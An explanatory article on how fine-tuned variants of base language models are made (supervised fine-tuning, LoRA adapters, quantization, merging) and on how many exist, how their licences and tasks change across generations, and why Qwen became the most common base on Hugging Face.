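# Fine-tuned variants of a single base model, and the pipelines of RLHF, synthetic data and synthetic training that produce them

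## What a base model is and what counts as a variant of it

A fine-tuned variant is an AI model made by training an existing model further. The starting point is usually a base model, a large neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts. Adapting a finished model costs far less, so a popular base model can have thousands of variants, including chat assistants, coding tools, models for one language or profession, compressed copies that fit on a laptop, and models trained to stop refusing requests.

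Outsiders can make most of these variants only if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the term "open weights" for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer may still keep the training data secret or attach a licence that limits what people do with the model.

### Predicting the next token

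A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. Many writers call them parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For any run of tokens the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models after pretraining, writes the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

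P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Pretraining makes real text more probable under this formula. At each position, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. This number is called the loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats this on more text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

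That procedure does not reward answering a question. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, a variant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

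Here the base model produced the right name, but in an older example the model didn't answer at all. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation, since such a request could easily come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version, began its answer with "People went to the moon".

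*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that untuned models tend to repeat the question, invent further questions, add background, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful. A suitable prompt can prevent much of this, so a base model can often answer a question even though it doesn't do so by default. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts three worked question-and-answer pairs before the real question, because base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. After three such pairs, the most likely continuation is an answer.

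Most developers now have a less clean starting point than the word "base" suggests. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively clean. Pretraining has also split into stages. The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, ran pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts to produce what *Olmo 3* (2025) presents as the base model. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) observes that where pretraining ends and fine-tuning begins is a matter of choice. In practice, the base model is the one the developer has when it decides that general-purpose training is finished.

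### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to get answers out of a text predictor is to train it on text in which answers follow questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that this method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still uses next-token prediction and changes only the data. Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. Pairing dangerous questions with refusals trains the model to refuse them.

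Lambert describes a few changes of detail. The loss covers the answer only. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, it is

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of y. The model reads the prompt but gets no training in predicting it, since nobody wants an assistant that writes its users' questions. A chat template, a fixed layout with special marker tokens, labels each stretch of text as coming from the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user or the assistant. After SFT, the marker that opens the assistant's turn calls up an answer, and the answer ends with a stop marker. That second habit is what the Llama base model lacked when it wandered off into the calendar.

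The updates are also smaller. For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times smaller. The datasets are small too. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples called No Robots was among the best available; Lambert now suggests around a million prompts as a foundation for later stages. Even No Robots can visibly change a model's behavior. In an exercise that accompanies the book, a base model with one billion weights at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps of training on No Robots, it gives the same prompts short answers and stops cleanly.

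Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining to make it useful or shape its behaviour. Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Synthetic data are training examples written wholly or partly by a model. Synthetic training has no settled meaning, but it can refer to training in which models or programs, rather than people, supply the tasks, grades or practice environments. According to OpenAI, the SFT and RLHF that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT together used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in pretraining.

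### Ways of making a variant

SFT and related methods determine what a model learns, but a developer must also decide which weights the training may change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original weights and ΔΦ is the change, which contains as many numbers as Φ₀. A full copy of GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, so storing a fully fine-tuned version for each of a hundred tasks would take about 35 terabytes.

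Continued pretraining usually alters all the weights as well. The developer trains the model on every token of additional raw documents, such as Finnish text or court records, as in the original run. This is useful for a language or field that the original data covered thinly. The resulting model still continues a prompt instead of answering it, unless SFT follows.

An adapter keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The best-known design is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights, each of which turns an input x into an output W₀x. LoRA adds two more matrices, A and B, so that the output becomes W₀x + BAx. Training changes A and B but not W₀. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base.

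The shapes of A and B let LoRA train far fewer weights than the original matrix contains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a width of 4,096 as its example, and a square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16, which makes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 new weights, or about 0.8 percent of the original. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the adapter can change all 16.8 million entries, but not independently, because each row of the change is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. LoRA relies on the assumption that adapting a model to a task needs only a few such directions. This assumption held on GPT-3, where Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough, compared with a rank of 12,288 for the full matrix.

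With rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the file for one GPT-3 variant shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred variants therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, 350 of them for the shared base. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The owner can also add BA to W₀ and save the sum as a full-size model that runs at the usual speed, so the size of a published file is weak evidence of how its maker trained it.

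In its simplest form, quantization needs no further training. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, they would take up about 88 gigabytes, plus some overhead. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one, typically with a separate scale for each small block of weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) defines compression as making a model smaller "while not compromising on performance", but this is more an aim than a guarantee, since coarser rounding loses more precision.

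Merging makes a new model by arithmetic on the weights of old ones. Subtract a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and the remainder, τ, is everything the tuning did. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* added this remainder back in different strengths, running base + ατ with α between 0 and 1.25. A value of 0 gives the base, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 pushes past it. A merge can do the same with two variants at once:

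merged = base + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂

If both strengths are one half, the merged model is the average of the two variants, because ½(base + τ₁) + ½(base + τ₂) = base + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂. The sum makes sense only if the models' weights correspond one to one, so people mostly merge models that share a base.

### Inherited weights as the test

All of these methods start from the weights of an existing model, and this is what makes the result a variant. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced which models people download from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and hired annotators to record the ancestry of the most popular ones. Under the annotators' instructions, a model is derived if its maker took an existing model's weights and then trained them further, quantized them or merged them with others. Using the same architecture or code does not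 count.

This test is based on a model's history rather than its similarity to another model, which is a matter of degree and depends on what one measures. It also gives a definite answer in most awkward cases.

A quantized copy counts as a variant, even though its maker may not have intended to change the model's behavior and most users would call it the same model. Re-uploading a model with its weights unchanged does not create a variant.

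An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights but can't be used without them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which maps descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, counts adapters as derivatives, along with fine-tunes, quantizations and merges. The reward model in RLHF is also a variant, although it scores answers rather than writing them. Lambert notes that developers usually make it by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model.

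A merge is a variant of each of its parents, so it doesn't fit a family tree in which every model has one parent. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they compared the traits of related models. If the parents share a base model, the merge still descends from a single base.

If a laboratory copies Llama's published design exactly but starts training from random weights, the result is not a variant of Llama, even if the laboratory gathers similar data and ends up with a similar model.

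The definition is hardest to apply to distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher. The student does not inherit the teacher's weights, so it is not a variant of the teacher, however closely it imitates it, though it may well be a variant of another model. Alpaca, from 2023, belongs to a group of early models whose makers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on largely model-written examples to get behaviour like ChatGPT's. By inheritance, it is a variant of LLaMA only. Longpre and colleagues handle this by asking separately about training methods, including distillation. Tracing the source of a model's behaviour requires knowing both which model it inherited its weights from and how it was trained.

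Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos. For an earlier pair, from June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics in Fable's place. That kind of safeguard is part of the software around the model and doesn't change the weights. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, filters and web access. On Anthropic's description, then, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two systems built on one model, and neither is a variant of the other. If Anthropic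 had trained extra refusals into Fable's weights, Fable would count as a variant, though customers would have trouble telling the difference from outside.

### What depends on the definition

The definition of a variant affects how downloads are counted. When someone downloads a quantized copy of a DeepSeek model, the download could be credited to whoever quantized it or to DeepSeek, and Longpre and colleagues regard both choices as valid. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent, ahead of DeepSeek at 9.6 percent. Because lmstudio-community mainly repackages other developers' models, crediting each download to the base model instead would shift most of its share to the companies that did the pretraining.

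Whether a model counts as a variant also matters for licensing, because the terms on a base model may bind whoever builds on its weights. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models tend to have looser licences than their parents, sometimes in ways that depart from the parent's terms. A student model that inherits no weights falls outside rules about derivatives, so developers who want to restrict distillation need a separate term in the licence or the terms of service.

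*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to the EU's product liability directive, 2024/2853, as a way to hold those who deploy modified models responsible. Whether a model inherits its weights from the base model is a coarse test for that purpose, because it groups a hobbyist who rounds the weights to fit a laptop with someone who trains the model to stop refusing requests. A regulator would probably want to treat them differently.

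## How many variants exist and how they descend from one another

Nobody has a complete list of variants. The closest thing is Hugging Face, where uploaders can tag a model with the one it came from. At the end of November 2026 the site held more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's fall report. That total includes models trained from scratch and models with no stated parent, so the number of known variants is much smaller.

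The twenty organisations whose models have the most declared derivatives account for about 424,000 in total, according to *hf derivatives monthly*, a table on the site. Just over half of these are adapters. The true number of variants is higher by an unknown amount, because the table lists no merges for any of the twenty, although people do upload them, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use doesn't need to upload it.

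### Trees built from declared parents

Laufer and colleagues relied on these declared links for their August 2025 map of 1.86 million models. They collected the metadata of every model then public on the site, and the text of any model card, the page where a developer describes a model. The metadata lists a model's name, creation date, downloads, task, licence, languages and other tags, including tags that name the parent of a fine-tune. The researchers built the family trees by joining each model to its declared parent.

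When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, spanned five generations. It contained the base model and 146 derivatives, many of them made by outside developers. Eighteen derivatives came directly from IBM's model, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Sixteen of the 18 had no derivatives of their own. The other two, both fine-tunes, gave rise to the remaining 128 models, or 88 percent of all derivatives, and most of those descended from just one of the two.

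Most fine-tunes sit close to the root of their family tree. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, but only 40,922 chains running from grandparent to parent to child, so about a fifth of fine-tunes start from a model that is itself a fine-tune. Fine-tunes are also spread very unevenly among parents. The same links yield nearly 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent, which is possible only if at least one parent has well over a thousand fine-tunes. The model with the most children of any kind was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

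The ten largest families grew along an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a levelling off.

### Why siblings look more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also measured how much related models resemble one another, comparing their metadata, not their weights or behaviour. For the main result, they treated each metadata record as a list of terms, gave more weight to terms that are frequent in that record and rare elsewhere, and calculated how closely two weighted lists matched. Two other similarity measures, and the same comparison on model cards, gave the same broad findings. The comparison leaves out merges, as well as adapters and quantized copies, which seldom have descendants of their own.

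Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and the similarity decreased as the number of generations between them grew. Oddly, two siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent.

If fine-tuning changed the records at random, a child should match its parent more often than its siblings. Suppose each child changes a trait, such as the licence, with probability m, independently of its siblings, and the new value is one of a very large number of possible values. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if neither has changed, which has probability (1 − m)², or if both picked the same new value, which is very unlikely. If m is 0.8, a child matches its parent 20 percent of the time and its sibling 4 percent of the time.

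Now suppose that every child that changes moves to the same new value. Siblings match if both changed or neither did:

P(siblings match) = (1 − m)² + m²

With m at 0.8, siblings match 68 percent of the time, while parent and child match 20 percent of the time. Siblings can match each other more often than they match their parent because they change in the same direction. In this simple model that happens only when m is above one half, so the changes must be frequent as well as directed. Laufer and colleagues interpret their result the same way.

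Licences and tasks change less often than that on average, so other parts of the record probably account for much of the effect. The parent tag may be one of them, because two siblings both carry a tag naming their common parent, while the parent does not. Unless the comparison removed such tags, some of the resemblance between siblings comes from how Hugging Face tags models.

The result also gives no information about how the models behave. A tutor for schoolchildren and a model trained never to refuse a request could have almost identical records if both are English text generators with the same base and licence.

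### What changes from parent to child

Licences changed in 14.98 percent of 320,065 recorded inheritances, or about 48,000 cases. Laufer and colleagues tested whether these changes had a direction by searching for the order of the 20 most common licences in which as many changes as possible went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. If changes were random, even the best order would fit only about half of them. The order they found matched the usual direction of change in 132 of 140 pairs of licences, and the direction of 84 percent of individual changes.

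Restrictive commercial licences came near the top, with Google's Gemma licence first, and permissive ones came further down. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it restricts some uses, such as generating pornography. When Gemma derivatives changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. Some models under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence had children under MIT, which allows people to sell copies.

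Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain the pattern, since an uploader can pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the parent model's terms. In either case, a new licence tag does not cancel the obligations in the parent's licence, so a company that relies on the tag of a third-generation variant may be breaking terms it has never seen.

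The declared task changed in 23 percent of cases, more often than the licence, and 95 percent of the task changes fit a single order. That order runs from low-level tasks such as guessing a missing word, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that it may mirror the stages in which developers build AI systems.

Lists of supported languages got shorter and shifted towards English. More than 75 percent of the models that list any language include English, and 4.4 percent include Chinese. The number of Chinese developers on the site was growing, but there had been no matching shift towards Chinese. A shorter list is poor evidence that a model has lost a language, because its developer may have listed only the language of the new training data.

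A parent's model card was also about twice as long as its child's on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. Around 30 percent of derivative models had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that training software wrote at least part of the text. Readers will often learn more about a variant's data from the base model's page, though that page can't describe the later training.

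### Which base models people build on

Laufer and colleagues included every kind of model on the site. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed only about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and models that produce no text. They counted a derivative if one of these models was listed as its base and it had more than five lifetime downloads. They excluded re-uploads in formats such as GGUF and MLX, which people use to run models on their own computers, because these would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

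By this count, the share of new derivatives built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. The share built on European models, chiefly from the French company Mistral, fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent. All Chinese developers together had 70 percent in February 2026, so Qwen made up almost all of China's share. Few people were fine-tuning DeepSeek's models, although DeepSeek is at least as famous as Qwen.

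It is less clear when Qwen became the leading base for derivatives. Lambert and Brand write that this happened as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got through their filter, and they give Meta the lead for the second half of the year. Qwen's lasting rise began with the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. The 69 percent figure covers only the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen's share stayed at 40 percent or more and grew slowly, which is probably a better guide to its normal position.

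These shares cover new derivatives, whereas *hf derivatives monthly* gives accumulated totals: 134,553 for Qwen, 74,703 for Google and 38,818 for Meta. But 94,320 of Qwen's derivatives are adapters, and Google leads on fine-tunes, with 32,433 to Qwen's 28,908 and Meta's 21,056. The ranking of base models therefore depends on whether a 35-megabyte adapter counts as much as a full set of retrained weights. Google's total probably includes many older or more specialised models that Lambert and Brand do not track.

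Hugging Face examined the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026. Most were fine-tunes, quantized copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's summer report. Counting models by the uploader's nationality would therefore not show where the weights came from. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each uploaded more than 200 new models in 2026, many of them optimised for their own chips.

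### Why counts of Qwen's variants disagree

Published counts of Qwen variants in 2026 range from 113,000 to more than 300,000. The lowest is from the spring edition of Hugging Face's *State of Open Source* report (2026), which also gives a second, much larger number. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes the summer figure. The highest appeared in the press in August. Rai (2026) reported it in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, and Zhang (2026) attributed it to the Qwen team in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*.

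| Qwen variants | Source | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| over 113,000 | Hugging Face, March 2026 | derivatives of the Qwen family |
| 134,553 | *hf derivatives monthly*, undated | adapters, fine-tunes, quantized copies and a few others |
| 151,448 | summer report, quoted by Constellation Research | Qwen-based derivatives on Hugging Face |
| over 170,000 | fall report, summarised by 凤凰网 | models built on Qwen |
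| over 200,000 | Hugging Face, March 2026 | every model with a Qwen tag |
| over 300,000 | Qwen team, cited by Zhang, August 2026 | derivatives on the company's own count |

Growth explains the differences among the first four rows. In its summer report, Hugging Face put the increase at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the total would take about 200 days to rise from 113,000 to 151,448, which would date the data behind the spring figure to around January 2026. Another four months would add about 24,000, for a total of about 175,000, in line with the fall report. The undated table would be from about May. The four figures appear to be one series, counted in much the same way at different times.

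The figures of 113,000 and 200,000 come from the same spring report, so growth cannot explain the difference. The larger figure counts all models that tag Qwen, whether or not Hugging Face lists them as derivatives of the family. It probably includes variants that the smaller figure misses because their makers never filled in the parent field. It probably also includes models that are not variants, because they share Qwen's architecture or have some other connection with it but inherit none of its weights.

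The Qwen team's figure of 300,000 is about twice what Hugging Face reported in the same month, and may include indirect descendants. Including them can change a count greatly. Granite, for example, has five direct fine-tunes, 18 direct children of all kinds and 146 descendants in the whole tree. For Qwen, the main complication is that other accounts republish its models. Hugging Face names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, a count of direct links credits the result to Unsloth, the declared parent, and only a count of the whole tree credits it to Qwen.

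Format conversions could also add to the company's total, but quantized copies make up only 7 percent of Qwen's derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, too few to account for a doubling. The team may also have counted models on other sites, such as ModelScope in China. Alibaba has an interest in using the widest definition, so its figure is best read as an upper estimate. The most recent count of variants with a declared Qwen parent on Hugging Face is 170,000.

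### How many of them people use

Most public models are rarely downloaded. The number of models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. 华尔街见闻, citing the summer report, says that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent of repositories, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. These figures cover both originals and variants, so the proportions for variants alone could be somewhat different.

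In the spring, Hugging Face had put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. New uploads can't account for the jump. Even if half of the 2.43 million models present in January had fewer than 200 downloads, and so did all of the 530,000 added by the end of July, the share would be only 59 percent. Hugging Face must have counted differently in the two reports, or used much older data in the first. Downloads are extremely concentrated in both reports, with the 200 most popular models accounting for 49.6 percent of the total in the spring one.

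Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, but they have spread across a wider range of publishers. Longpre and colleagues compiled weekly download histories for 851,000 models, covering 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. According to Hugging Face's summary of that research, industry's share of downloads fell from around 70 percent before 2022 to about 37 percent in 2025, while the share of independent and unaffiliated developers rose from 17 to 39 percent. Many of these independents quantize, adapt and redistribute models that companies trained, so their growing share reflects who prepares the copies people run much more than who does the pretraining.

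Downloads are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts one whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software tests and bots fetch the same small models repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once, store it and serve it to any number of customers. Both effects make small models look more popular than they are. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion for 1 percent. Totals also vary by source. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) noted that in August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen, while Hugging Face's statistics showed 2.045 billion for the year.

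Lambert and Brand argue that their usage data show the same trends as downloads. This holds for the rise of Chinese models as a group, but less well for individual developers. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests on to many models. In January 2026, DeepSeek handled 31.1 percent of the text processed by OpenRouter's ten most-used open models, and the phone maker Xiaomi handled 27.2 percent. Most new variants at the time came from Qwen. A top-ten list understates Qwen's use, which is spread over dozens of models, but the most fine-tuned model can still differ from the one most people send their questions to.

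Uploads are also becoming a weaker sign of human interest, because an AI agent can produce and upload a hundred adapters that nobody opens. 凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. Repositories include datasets and small applications as well as models, so the share for variants is unknown.

These family trees all depend on what uploaders choose to declare. If the maker of a variant leaves the parent field blank, the model appears to have no ancestors, and its descendants form a separate tree. If the maker enters the wrong parent, the variant and all its descendants appear in the wrong place. Laufer and colleagues found that missing model cards were far more common among models with no recorded relatives, so the models that are hardest to place are often the least documented. Even a correct tag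 records only that one model came from another. It doesn't show how long the maker trained the variant, on what data, or whether it still refuses the requests that its parent refused.

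## Why a strong base model is followed by many variants

The usual explanation for the thousands of variants runs as follows:

1. Pretraining a base model costs a great deal, and fine-tuning one costs little.
2. A single base model already has abilities that are useful for many tasks.
3. People want models for different tasks, languages and machines.
4. They can get the weights, and the software to alter them.
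5. So when a better base model appears, many people adapt it instead of training their own.

The first four points explain why open models have variants, but not why a better base should have more of them, since they apply to any open model regardless of quality. To explain that, the argument also has to assume that people compare the available bases and pick the best, and this assumption has the weakest evidence.

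### What fine-tuning costs

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

Pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰, which is 36,000 times fewer because it uses 36,000 times fewer tokens. Training an adapter instead lowers the computation from six operations per parameter per token to about four, because the program doesn't calculate updates for the base model's own weights.

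The compute needed for fine-tuning still depends on the size of the model. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, so only those weights count in the rule. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a tenth of the figure for the 32-billion-parameter model, though the computer still has to store all the weights.

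The ratio of 36,000 exaggerates the difference in money because it compares one successful run of each kind and leaves out staff, data and failed attempts. For a small fine-tune, the examples can easily cost more than the computing, unless another model writes them. Long reinforcement learning narrows the gap further, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task to learn from. OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT is less than 2 percent of pretraining, so the ratio could be as low as 50 to 1. Fine-tuning would still be much cheaper than pretraining, so the premise about cost holds. But hobbyists can afford only the cheaper kinds of post-training, and variants that need weeks of reinforcement learning will come mostly from companies.

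### What a base model can already do

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provided evidence that a base model needs little further training to become useful. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection. They chose varied prompts and answers in a consistent style. The examples came to about 750,000 tokens, and training went through them up to 15 times. By the rule above, that is at most 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a fortieth of the billion-token run.

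Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues had trained on 52,000 examples. The Alpaca comparison is the most informative because both models started from the same LLaMA weights. Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA on 20 prompts unlike any in its training data and rated 45 percent of the answers excellent and 20 percent failures.

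"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, one base model can serve many purposes because its variants mostly bring out what it has already learned.

*LIMA* is weaker evidence for harder tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that its experiments mainly tested chat, where a change of style can help a lot, so they left it unclear how much tuning improves reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what alignment teaches, added only that part to a base model and compared the result with the fully aligned model. That part accounted for much of the gain, especially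 in safety and reducing toxic language, but not all of it.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "knowledge" and "capabilities", which neither side had defined precisely, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this kind of measure, a base model is well suited to a task if adding a short program is enough to make it perform well. There is a separate dispute over whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacked.

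*LIMA* also does not show that a better base makes better variants. A direct test would tune several bases of different quality in the same way. The comparison with Alpaca kept the base fixed and changed the data, while the comparisons with GPT-4 and DaVinci003 changed both. *LIMA* does show that one strong base was enough for many everyday requests, which supports the second premise but not the conclusion.

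### Different needs, and access to the weights

Users have different needs. Hugging Face notes in its spring report that models with a few hundred million parameters handle search, tagging and document processing, while those with a few billion do coding and reasoning. Governments can fine-tune open models on local data under their own laws. Startups adapt much bigger models. The software company Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a fine-tune of a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

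However, meeting a different need doesn't always require changing a model's weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Cursor also combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. A company can adapt a model by writing a better prompt or giving it documents to consult, and neither creates a variant. If a new base follows instructions more reliably, some users who would have fine-tuned the old one can use a prompt instead. A better base can therefore reduce demand for some variants while increasing it for others.

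A strong base model can be followed by many public variants only if people can download its weights. The strongest models are closed, so outsiders cannot upload variants of them. Some developers let customers tune a closed model through an online service, but the tuned models stay on the developer's computers and never enter a public family tree. Developers can also stop releasing weights. Xu and colleagues note that Meta released Llama's weights widely through 2025 but launched its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

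### Economic models of fine-tuning

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, treat adaptation as a bargain between two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to one field. They first agree on the generalist's share of the revenue, δ. The generalist then raises the model's performance to α₀, and the specialist raises it further to α₁. If revenue equals final performance, their profits are

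generalist: δα₁ − cost of reaching α₀

specialist: (1 − δ)α₁ − cost of going from α₀ to α₁

In the simplest case, each firm's cost is a constant, c₀ or c₁, times the square of the improvement it makes. Each firm then invests until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns:

α₀ = δ / (2c₀)

α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ) / (2c₁)

Suppose c₀ is 1 and c₁ is ½, so the specialist can improve the model more cheaply than the generalist. If the generalist keeps all the revenue, the specialist contributes nothing and the generalist earns a profit of 0.25. If the generalist takes two thirds, the specialist doubles the model's performance from ⅓ to ⅔, and the generalist earns 0.33. The owner of a base model can therefore earn more by sharing revenue with those who adapt it, even when it could set the terms itself.

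When a base model can be used in many fields, Laufer and colleagues divide specialists into contributors, who improve the model before selling it, free-riders, who sell it as it is, and abstainers, who don't use it. A better base makes more fields profitable, so some abstainers enter. They become contributors only if a small further improvement would earn more than it costs. If improvements bring diminishing returns, a better base can also turn contributors into free-riders, who make no variant. The theory therefore predicts that a better base will have more users, but more variants only where further tuning is still profitable.

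This theory does not fit open models well. Someone who fine-tunes a model under the Apache 2.0 licence owes its developer no share of the revenue, so δ is zero. The first formula then gives α₀ = 0, meaning nobody would build the base model. The theory leaves out developers' income from other sources. Alibaba, for example, charges companies to host and run its open Qwen models.

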